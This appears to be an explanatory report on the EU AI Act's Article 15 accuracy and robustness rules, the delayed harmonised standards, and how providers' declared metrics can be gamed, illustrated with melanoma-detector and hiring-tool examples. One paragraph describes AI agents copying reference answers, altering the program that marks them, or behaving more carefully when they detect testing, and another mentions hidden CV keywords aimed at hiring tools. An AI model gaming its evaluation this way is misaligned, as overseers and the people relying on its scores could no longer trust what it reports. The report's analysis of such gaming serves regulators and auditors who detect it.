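# The EU AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements and the detection of metric gaming

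## What Article 15 requires and what it means to game a metric

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act bans a few practices, sets detailed product rules for "high-risk" systems, and regulates most other software lightly or not at all. Article 15, one of the product rules, requires a high-risk AI system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them.

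A declared accuracy figure can be true and still be of little use to a buyer. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) starts with a skin-cancer app that supposedly detects melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is rare. Suppose 200 of every 100,000 people screened have it. A program that labels every photograph "no melanoma" is right 99,800 times, so it scores 99.8% while finding none of the 200 cancers. A program that finds 180 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy people scores about 99.0%. An inspector who checked only the declared figure would confirm the first program's score and rank it above the second.

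A program like that scores well without doing the task its maker sells it for. Whether any check against a declared metric could expose it depends partly on statistics and partly on what the Act requires, of whom, and from what date.

### Which systems, whose duty, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses. The law firm Arthur Cox gives the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic practices. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component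 of one, and the product must undergo an outside assessment before sale. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think a melanoma detector would likely qualify. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), issued for comment, contain practical examples for classifying systems.

Under the Act, the company that develops the melanoma app and sells it under its own name is the provider, and a clinic that uses the app is a deployer. The provider must comply with Article 15, while the deployer must follow the instructions for use and monitor how the system performs. The provider also defines the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use, which gives it a good deal of control over what a score means. An app for screening the general public and an app for ranking moles that already worry a dermatologist may contain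 the same model, but melanoma is far more common among the worrying moles, so the same score means different things in the two settings.

Article 15 is worded openly because of how the EU regulates products. Under the New Legislative Framework, a law states "essential requirements", which are results to achieve or risks to control, and leaves the technical methods to voluntary harmonised standards. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that this approach has worked for many traditional products but fits AI less well, because a model's behaviour is statistical and the acceptable error depends on context. The accuracy and robustness standards are still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

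No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products, but neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Papers written before summer 2026, including several that discuss accuracy under the Act, give the old dates.

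Four details of the amendment affect who will ever have to declare a metric:

- Older systems stay outside the rules. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, it can go on selling that type until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.
- Machinery leaves the direct reach of Article 15. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
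- For other Annex I products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where parts of Articles 9 to 15 may give way to product law that protects people equally well. A melanoma app that falls under medical device law could be affected.
- The definition of "safety component" is narrower. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

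The amendment did not change the wording of Article 15. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* matches the older version on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Articles 8, 9 and 13, which determine much of what Article 15 means in practice, also kept their wording.

### The five paragraphs

Article 15(1) requires providers to design and develop high-risk AI systems so that they achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The Act sets no numerical threshold for any kind of system. Article 8(1) and Recital 74 in the Act's preamble tie the level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025),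 which asks the European standards bodies to write the technical detail, describes the state of the art as accepted good practice that need not include the latest research. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues knew of no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court decision that would help a provider work out what "appropriate" means.

**Paragraph 2** requires the Commission, working with bodies that specialise in metrology (the science of measurement), to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page gives the background, which is EU law on weighing and measuring instruments. Accuracy is harder to check in an AI system that screens job applicants than in a shop scale, because an inspector can test the scale with a one-kilogram weight but has no equivalent standard for a suitable applicant. When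 Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote, it was uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks.

The declared metric comes from Article 15(3), which requires the instructions for use to state the system's levels of accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics". The provider chooses which metrics are relevant, though two other articles limit that choice slightly. Article 9(8) requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. Article 13 requires the instructions to give the level of accuracy at which the provider tested and validated the system "and which can be expected", along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. The declared figure is therefore a forecast as well as a test result. Recital 74 says providers should communicate it clearly and without "misleading statements",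 although recitals guide interpretation and are not binding.

**Paragraph 4** covers robustness. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that come from interaction with people or other systems. Suggested means include backup and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after sale, its biased outputs may become inputs for later operation, and providers must eliminate or reduce the risk of such feedback loops as far as possible. For example, if a provider retrains a hiring tool every year on the applicants it recommended the year before, the tool's agreement with the record will tend to rise whether or not it picks better people, because its own past choices increasingly make up the record.

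**Paragraph 5** covers cybersecurity, which means resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It lists attacks that tamper with training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause a mistake, and attacks on confidentiality. Under the Omnibus, a system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on products with digital elements, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but not its accuracy and robustness requirements.

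### What "accuracy" means in the Act

In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the share of all predictions that are correct. "Classification accuracy" is a safer term for this, because "accuracy" has a different meaning in the Act.

The ambiguity drew criticism in early 2022, when the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warned that the draft Act relied incorrectly on accuracy metrics (Shrishak, 2023, *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request*). It gave the example of cancer diagnosis, where a system with high accuracy may still miss many cancers, possibly with fatal results. The Commission's first request to the standards bodies, in May 2023, met the objection by defining accuracy as the "capability of the AI system to perform the task" for which it was designed. Under this definition, statistical accuracy is only one of several possible metrics. The 2025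 request repeats the definition almost word for word.

A request to standards bodies does not bind providers, so this definition would carry limited weight on its own. But Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, reach much the same definition from the Act itself. Article 3(18) defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", and Article 15(3) refers to accuracy metrics in the plural. They conclude that accuracy in Article 15 means performance in this broad sense. No court has ruled on the point, and none could have, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply. Still, their reading looks fairly secure. It implies that the program that always answers "no melanoma" has practically no accuracy, whatever its score.

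Article 15 therefore requires both a capability (paragraph 1) and a number that is supposed to represent it (paragraph 3).

### Metric gaming

Some notation helps to keep the two apart. Let *M* be the score a provider declares, measured on test data, and let *V* be how well the system does its intended task in use. In the simplest case both are averages:

*M* = average, over the test cases, of *s*(output, recorded answer)

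*V* = average, over the cases met in use, of *w*(output, true answer)

Here *s* is the scoring rule behind the declared metric. The function *w* measures how much an output is worth to the people who depend on it, so a missed melanoma can weigh far more than a false alarm. The provider can calculate *M* before sale, but *V* is harder to obtain, and sometimes nobody can observe it in full. For example, an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

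Metric gaming means that *M* is high for reasons that do not raise *V*. A gap between *M* and *V* is a reason to suspect gaming but does not prove it, since bad luck or a change in the world can also cause a gap. *M* and *V* may also have different units, so subtracting one from the other may make no sense. Gaming can be unintentional. It can happen in four main ways.

**A badly chosen metric or proxy label.** The metric in the melanoma example is bad because *s* counts every correct answer equally and healthy people supply nearly all of them, while *w* depends heavily on the few who are ill. A proxy label causes similar trouble through the recorded answers. Suppose an employer buys a tool to find people who will do a job well, and the provider trained and tested it on whom recruiters hired in the past. If the recruiters judged 70% of applicants correctly, the tool agrees with them 95% of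 the time, and its disagreements are unrelated to their mistakes, then the tool judges 68% of applicants correctly (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30). Perfect agreement would raise *M* by five points, to its maximum, but would raise *V* by only two points, to 70%. Article 10 of the Act touches on this problem by requiring providers to formulate their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent.

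Even when the metric and the labels are sound, a model can learn a **shortcut**, a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data without being evidence for it. Suppose clinics tend to lay a ruler beside moles that look dangerous, and a ruler appears in 90% of the melanoma photographs and 5% of the harmless ones. A model that detects only rulers will catch about 90% of melanomas and wrongly flag about 5% of harmless moles on any test set from the same clinics. It will catch no melanomas in photographs that people take at home without rulers. The company could report the test results honestly without anyone there knowing about the shortcut.

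Software agents that can open files and run commands can sometimes interfere with their own evaluation, unlike an image classifier, which only returns a label. An agent that screens job applications might find the reference answers in a folder it can read and copy them, or it might alter the program that marks its work. A system might also detect signs that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use. In these cases the score no longer measures performance on the task, and a more capable system has more ways to cause this.

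A provider may have an ordinary model but try several test sets, metrics or versions and declare the best result. An experiment that Frohnapfel and colleagues ran for another purpose shows how much this can inflate a score. They built an artificial dataset in which half the cases had random labels, so no classifier could be right on more than about 75% of cases in the long run. They then trained 10,000 models, each on fresh data, and the best test accuracy was about 78.2%. Luck is enough to explain the excess, because with a test set of 2,000 cases, half of them randomly labelled, chance moves a model's score by roughly 0.8 percentage points either way, and the luckiest of 10,000 models should score about three points too high. The researchers used the top score only to set a threshold for their analysis, which is legitimate. A provider who declared it as a product's expected performance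 would overstate *V* by about three points. Choosing among many tests for one model inflates the score in the same way as choosing among many models on one test.

Article 9(8)'s rule that metrics and thresholds must be set before testing is aimed at something like this last practice. It helps less against a shortcut, because a model that relies on rulers will pass a threshold set in advance as easily as one set afterwards. A gamed score can also plainly breach the Act without anyone noticing.

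Ordinary error is different from gaming. A melanoma detector that misses one cancer in ten, and whose instructions say so, has an imperfect *M* and an imperfect *V*, and better recognition of melanoma would raise both. The people it fails may still have a grievance. Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that many models can be about equally accurate at a task yet disagree about particular individuals, so a person's result may depend on which model the provider happened to choose. They argue that providers should help deployers spot such cases, because the Act in places calls for performance regarding "specific persons" as well as for overall levels. These disagreements don't make the overall score a misleading measure of performance on the overall task. Nor is it gaming when a model earns its score and is then used on a population that has changed. Its *V* has fallen since the test, and the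 monitoring duties exist to catch that.

Attacks by outsiders differ in who is responsible and what they want. Someone who alters a photograph so that a detector misreads it wants one wrong output, which lowers *V* but leaves the declared *M* unchanged. A job applicant who fills a CV with hidden keywords does much the same to a hiring tool. Article 15(5) addresses unauthorised third parties of this kind, and a provider can defend against them with access controls, input checks and similar measures. Those defences do not correct a poor label, a ruler in the photographs or a favourable choice of test set, which are already present when the provider writes the instructions for use.

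## What the European standards will ask a provider to do

The EU expects harmonised standards to supply the detail that Article 15 leaves open, though providers may show compliance in some other way. Their effect on metric gaming depends largely on what the accuracy standard requires. If it requires every provider to report the share of cancers that its detector finds, a company could hardly sell the program that always answers "no melanoma". If it only requires providers to record why they chose their metric, the same program might meet the standard, and the company would also gain a legal presumption that it complies.

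### From the Commission's request to presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees, to write the AI standards. It adopted the first request, M/593, in May 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, and replaced it in 2025 with a version that fits the final text. CEN and CENELEC call the 2025 version an amendment and number it M/613, although legally it repeals M/593.

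The standards are written by JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 meeting, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). European Commission officials attend as observers. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its staff had registered with the committee. They explain the law and try to spot problems early, but they do not vote or draft the standards.

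Before each requested standard goes out for public comment, the Commission also checks whether it could qualify for harmonised status. The checklist, agreed with CEN and CENELEC, is directly relevant to gaming. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. When the Commission applied these criteria to all the AI drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

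The next step is the public enquiry, in which anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body. CEN and CENELEC members normally then hold a formal vote. In October 2025, with the work badly late, the two organisations decided to skip that vote for the AI standards if the enquiry goes well, and to give six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* says that where the vote is skipped, JTC 21 will deal with enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. A required test that misses shortcuts may therefore be published unchanged even if someone correctly points this out during the enquiry.

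The European Commission assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Only the citation creates a presumption of conformity. A draft of the Commission's 2025 request restates the limit in Article 40(1) of the Act, under which the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". Annex Z of each standard matches its clauses to the articles of the law, showing which requirements the presumption covers.

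An authority can rebut the presumption of conformity with evidence about a particular system. A member state or the European Parliament can also object to the standard itself, after which the Commission may restrict or withdraw the citation. But a provider that follows a cited accuracy standard is initially presumed to comply, so anyone who suspects gaming will need evidence beyond the declared score.

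### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), a consultation version of the first request, required the accuracy standards to lay down specifications for ensuring an appropriate level of accuracy and for allowing providers to declare their metrics and levels. The standards also had to define, "where justified", metrics and tools for measuring the accuracy of particular kinds of system "against suitably defined levels". All the standards had to contain objectively verifiable criteria and workable methods for assessing compliance, to the extent necessary.

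This invited the committee to go further than Article 15 does. For instance, the committee could have named the measures that every skin-cancer detector must report. The words "where justified" left that decision to the committee, and a footnote acknowledged that standards cannot always consider each intended purpose. It suggested that they instead offer a range of technical options for the manufacturer to assess for its own system. The manufacturer can then pick the option that makes its system look best, unless the standard also constrains the choice.

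On robustness, the draft listed errors, faults and inconsistencies, the system's interactions with its environment, and feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. It did not mention shortcuts or tests on data from a new source. "Interactions with the environment" could cover a detector trained on photographs taken in clinics and then used on photographs taken at home, but the committee could also satisfy the phrase with tests of sensor faults and corrupted files.

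### The accuracy and robustness drafts

JTC 21 first planned to cover accuracy and robustness in one document. According to ETUC, the committee's "AI trustworthiness framework" had two parts in December 2025. Part 1 (prEN 18229-1, where "prEN" marks a draft European standard) covered logging, transparency and human oversight. Part 2 (prEN 18229-2) covered accuracy and robustness, and the committee expected to open its public enquiry on 11 February 2026.

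By July 2026, the number 18229-2 had been reassigned to transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists separate parts for logging, transparency (Part 2) and human oversight, but none for accuracy or robustness. A new project on accuracy, Part 4, began on 4 August 2026, according to the German standards body's register, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN opened Part 5, on robustness, the same day.

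| | December 2025 plan | July 2026 list | Since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | Logging | Logging |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency | Transparency |
| prEN 18229-3 | – | Human oversight | Human oversight |
| prEN 18229-4 | – | – | Accuracy |
| prEN 18229-5 | – | – | Robustness |

The old number still causes confusion. Commentary based on the 2025 plan calls prEN 18229-2 the accuracy standard, and even DIN keeps the title "Accuracy and robustness" on its entry for Part 2, although its summary describes a document about transparency. DIN lists a draft of that document, dated January 2027, which probably won't explain how to test accuracy.

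For Parts 4 and 5, DIN lists only a working group and a start date, with no draft, and it gives no reason for the split. The most likely explanation is a general reorganisation, since the old Part 1 was also split into three and the series now has one part per topic. That matches the Commission's request, which had listed accuracy and robustness separately since 2022, and it would address the Commission's complaint about structure. Separate documents could also let work on one subject continue if the other is delayed. The drawback for detecting gaming is that a shortcut concerns both subjects. It inflates the accuracy score, but usually only a robustness test, run under changed conditions, reveals it. If neither document requires the provider to compare the two results, each can look satisfactory by itself.

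### EN 18286 and what it leaves out

Quality management has moved much faster. EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires a provider to run a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and maintaining its products. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, 2026). The Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es reports in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* that the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026. Because this is a trade report, a provider who wants to rely on the presumption of conformity should check the official entry.

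EN 18286 took about a year to go from an enquiry draft, dated October 2025, to its reported citation. At the same pace, an accuracy draft would have to enter enquiry by about December 2026 to be cited before the high-risk rules start to apply to Annex III systems in December 2027. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to have the AI standards available by the last quarter of 2026, but they now look unable to meet that date for accuracy and robustness.

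A company can follow EN 18286 without showing that its accuracy figure means anything. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry with a free sample of the October 2025 draft, includes the full contents list. The clause on verification and validation takes up roughly one of the draft's more than fifty pages. An annex explains how the document relates to other harmonised standards, where the technical detail presumably belongs. The sample defines "effectiveness" in the usual language of management standards, as the extent to which a company carries out its plans and achieves the planned results. By this definition, a company that plans for 99.8% classification accuracy and measures 99.8% has been effective, even if its program finds no cancers.

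Quality management could still help against one kind of gaming, in which a provider tries twenty test sets and declares only the best result. A system that required the provider to record every test run would give an auditor a record of the other nineteen. The draft has a clause on documented information, defined to include evidence of compliance and results achieved, but the definition alone doesn't settle whether discarded runs count.

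The Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, as sufficient for Article 17, because "risk" means something different in that standard than in the Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that international work on AI has tended to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the people AI affects. The difference also matters for metrics, since a clinic worried about its costs might choose a measure that penalises false alarms, whereas a patient would care more about missed cancers.

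### The supporting documents

Several narrower documents cover how to measure particular kinds of system. For an image classifier such as the melanoma app, the relevant draft is prEN 18281, on computer vision. It covers how to measure the quality of a system's results to assess its "functional suitability", and gives guidance on selecting, implementing and interpreting evaluation methods. That aim is close to the Act's meaning of accuracy. But a detector that relies on rulers also produces excellent results on photographs from the clinics that use rulers, so whether an evaluation reveals that reliance depends on which photographs the method requires.

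ISO/IEC 23282 has much the same scope for systems that process language, such as a tool that reads CVs. It covers evaluation methods other than numerical metrics, which could include asking experts to judge a sample of outputs. The recorded answers for the hiring tool in the previous section were past recruiters' decisions. Experts who look at the applicants afresh might notice errors that measuring agreement with those decisions would miss, but they might also repeat the recruiters' mistakes.

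ISO/IEC 4213 covers how to measure performance in classification, regression (predicting a number), clustering and recommendation. All three documents were still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

Some parts of ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks, are already published. A further part, on selecting, applying and managing statistical methods, was out for ballot in December 2025. The series should help a provider measure how far performance falls when inputs change. How well it exposes shortcuts depends on which changes the provider tests. A network that relies on rulers in photographs will still detect them when the images are slightly darker or blurrier, so it may pass as robust.

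Two kinds of gaming start in the data, and a draft on datasets, prEN 18284, may matter more for those than anything on metrics. It defines ways to assess whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. A serious check on representativeness could reveal that rulers appear far more often in the melanoma photographs than in the others, but only if someone thinks to count them. Anyone seriously checking correctness would ask whether "the recruiter said yes" is a correct record of "this person will do the job well".

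Each of these documents creates a presumption of conformity only if the Commission cites it. The JRC expects a small number of general standards to contain the core requirements and refer to other standards for detail. An ISO document could therefore become important to providers if prEN 18229-4 refers to it, and the wording of that reference would determine whether providers must follow the document or may choose to consult it.

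### Procedure or substance?

The standards may fix a procedure but leave the metric and the threshold to the provider, who has the most to gain from an easy choice. Much of the public evidence points that way. The JRC thinks that standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, or to define fully how to measure them. It also doubts that they can list every robustness technique. The published scopes for computer vision and language refer to guidance on selecting a method. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry on an EU-funded project's website, the committee describes the accuracy part as "not specific to any particular sector". A document that covers cancer detectors, exam graders and border control could hardly set one numerical threshold for them all.

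The suspicion is probably right about thresholds but less convincing about metrics, because a standard can limit which metrics a provider can choose without prescribing one. The JRC wants general requirements for providers to show that their chosen metrics and thresholds are "demonstrably appropriate and effective", with explicit criteria for choosing them and for documenting the evidence.

A procedural rule can also expose a bad metric without naming a better one or setting a minimum score. Suppose a standard required every provider to report, beside its own score, the score of a program that always gives the most common answer. In the melanoma example, the product that always answers "no melanoma" would score the same as that program, and the useful detector would score lower. Any reader would see that a useless detector can beat a good one on classification accuracy.

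The ruler detector would pass that rule, because it outperforms any trivial program on photographs from the original clinics. A rule requiring tests on photographs taken the way customers will take them, without rulers, would catch it. Both rules are procedural, and neither sets a threshold, so which procedures the standards contain matters more than whether they are "only procedural".

It also matters whether the standards require a test or only recommend it. The JRC notes that a document made up only of guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. According to its published scope, the accuracy part will contain both "requirements" and "guidance". If the test on customers' photographs is only guidance, a provider can skip it and keep the presumption, but if it is a requirement, a provider who skips it hasn't followed the standard.

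"Demonstrably appropriate" also has a weakness, because somebody has to judge the demonstration. A provider could defend classification accuracy by correctly pointing out that the research literature uses it widely. Arbitrary choices are a fault under the Commission's checklist, so there is reason to expect criteria that would rule out this defence. But checks against the same list found problems with technical detail across the drafts in 2025, and no public draft of Part 4 yet shows whether the committee has solved them.

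### What outsiders can see

CEN and CENELEC treat working drafts as confidential, and under their internal rules the drafts should not be shared outside the participating bodies. The public has only a title, a number, the working group, a start date and a two-sentence scope for the accuracy standard, and no more than that for the robustness standard. The drafts may or may not already contain named metrics, mandatory comparisons or worked examples for medical imaging. Claims that the European standards "will require" a specific accuracy test are therefore guesses, unless they come from a committee member who is breaching confidentiality.

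Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman about the secrecy in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting, and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents. The European Commission replied that it holds no data on affiliations, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee. The survey results are behind a login on the same platform, and the committee's makeup does not show who writes the text.

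The Commission also rejected applying its rules for expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude companies that sell AI systems, and much of the technical knowledge with them. This is a reasonable defence of letting providers take part, since they know better than most how a model can score well for the wrong reasons. But they also have an interest in how strictly the standard requires them to check for this. Publishing affiliations and minutes would let outsiders weigh that interest without excluding anyone, though the Commission maintains that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

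The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that an overriding public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, observed that the Court had not decided whether this extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

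The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration and published the reply of the European Commission (2026) two days later. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards meaningfully before approving them, but stressed that procedures for designing such measures should be transparent. In an accompanying news item, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she called for more openness. This call does not make the drafts public, so for now the public enquiry remains the first point at which someone outside the process can read the accuracy requirements and look for gaps in them.

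The 2012 law that governs the whole system of European standards may also change. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes a Commission proposal to replace it.

### If the standards come late or fall short

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called common specifications, which would also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, but said it might issue guidance to fill gaps left by the delay and would reconsider common specifications if it judged the finished standards inadequate. Guidance would carry no presumption, but it could appear sooner, and the Commission would need only a sentence in it to warn providers against using classification accuracy for rare conditions. If no standards, specifications or guidance arrive in time, providers will still be bound by Article 15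 and will have to argue for themselves that their metrics are relevant.

The benchmarks that Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage seem further off. The Commission did not include them among the alternatives it named in its reply to the Ombudsman, and the July list from Luxembourg contains evaluation methods but no reference tests.

A shared benchmark could stop providers from choosing a favourable test set, which a general standard cannot do. For example, every melanoma detector might have to be tested on the same photographs, with independently confirmed diagnoses and from clinics that no provider had used for training. Providers could still tune their products to a benchmark that stayed the same for years, and if the photographs contained rulers, every product could learn to look for them.

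## Choosing the metric and justifying it

Because there is no finished accuracy standard or shared benchmark, each provider chooses its own metric. A bad choice can undermine all the later checks, because a tester who confirms the wrong number learns little about how well the system performs the task. Gaming also takes little effort to stop at this stage, since a reader can spot some bad metrics with simple arithmetic and no access to the system.

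Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues break the decision into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what level to accept. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each looks technical but also determines which errors matter most and who bears them.

### What the common metrics count

Suppose a company tests its melanoma detector on 10,000 skin lesions, of which 20 are melanomas. The detector's answers fall into four groups. True positives (TP) are melanomas that it flags, and false negatives (FN) are melanomas that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless lesions that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless lesions that it clears. Most of the usual metrics combine these four counts:

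- Classification accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all answers that are right.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged lesions that really are melanomas.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of melanomas that the detector finds. Doctors call it sensitivity.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of harmless lesions that the detector clears.
- Balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2.
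- F-score = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall). With β = 1 this is the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally. A larger β gives recall more weight.

Many detectors produce a score for each lesion, and the company picks a cut-off above which the product raises an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on that cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless lesion, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

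Suppose four products classify the same 10,000 lesions, 20 of which are melanomas. The first always answers "no" and the second always answers "yes". The third flags only one very obvious melanoma. The fourth is a useful detector with 90% recall and 95% specificity, so it finds 18 melanomas and wrongly flags 499 harmless lesions.

| | Always "no" | Always "yes" | Flags one melanoma | Useful detector |
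|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Precision | undefined | 0.2% | 100% | 3.5% |
| Recall | 0% | 100% | 5% | 90% |
| Specificity | 100% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 92.5% |
| F1 | 0% | 0.4% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| F-score with β = 2 | 0% | 1.0% | 6.2% | 15.1% |
| AUROC (yes/no answers only) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.925 |

Classification accuracy again ranks the product that finds no cancer above the useful detector. Recall, balanced accuracy, both F-scores and AUROC reverse that ranking. Precision cannot rank the two products, because it is undefined for a product that never flags cancer.

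Most of these metrics have weaknesses. A company that declares only recall can reach 100% by flagging everybody. F1 is commonly used for rare conditions, but it ranks the product that finds one melanoma in twenty above the one that finds eighteen, because the second product's false alarms lower its score heavily. Setting β to 2 reverses the ranking. A provider could therefore declare F1 to make a product that flags too few people look better, and cite respectable precedent for the choice. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) traces the AI Act's use of "accuracy" to guidelines from the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which warned in a footnote that accuracy might not be the most appropriate metric and offered F1 as an alternative.

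The useful detector has a clear lead only on balanced accuracy and AUROC, which agree here because these products give only yes/no answers. Neither metric is a safe default, because neither shows precision. A precision of 3.5% means that dermatologists would see about 29 patients for each melanoma found, which may be well worthwhile in a screening programme but would be intolerable in an app that tells people they have cancer.

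The choice of metric implies a judgement about how bad each error is. Suppose one missed melanoma counts as much as *U* false alarms. Always answering "no" then does as much harm as 20*U* false alarms, and the useful detector does as much as 2*U* + 499. The useful detector is better only if *U* is greater than about 28. Classification accuracy sets *U* to 1, usually without anyone having decided that it should. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, even stating a *U* is contentious, because it assumes that a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of a health service. But a provider who refuses to state one still adopts one by choosing a metric.

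### Balancing, measuring and accepting

A single combined score is convenient for a provider but makes its system harder to check. A detector with 95% recall and 90% specificity has the same balanced accuracy as the useful detector, 92.5%, but it misses one melanoma instead of two and raises about 1,000 false alarms instead of about 500. A hospital might have good reasons to want either, but it couldn't tell from the declared figure which one it was buying. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting the separate metrics for this reason. They add that the problem of priorities returns when the provider decides how high each metric must be.

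AUROC also ignores the cut-off, so a company can truthfully declare an excellent AUROC and then sell the product with a cut-off so strict that it misses half the melanomas. AUROC measures how well the scores rank lesions, but the patient receives only an alarm or no alarm, which depends on the cut-off. Publishing the four counts at the cut-off the product uses would reveal the missed melanomas and let a reader recalculate everything in the table except an AUROC based on the underlying scores.

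The way a provider measures a metric can change the result as much as the choice of metric does. If the company tests the useful detector on 1,000 melanomas and 1,000 harmless lesions, its precision is 94.7%, compared with 3.5% in the screening population, while recall and specificity stay the same. Precision therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the share of melanomas in the test set, even if the test photographs resemble those that customers will take.

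Sampling error usually gets too little attention. The 10,000 lesions are enough to estimate classification accuracy to within about half a percentage point, but recall is estimated from only 20 melanomas. Finding 18 of them is compatible with a true recall of roughly 70% to 97%. If a provider declares "90% recall, tested on 10,000 lesions", the statement is true, but most readers will think the 90% is based on far more evidence than it is.

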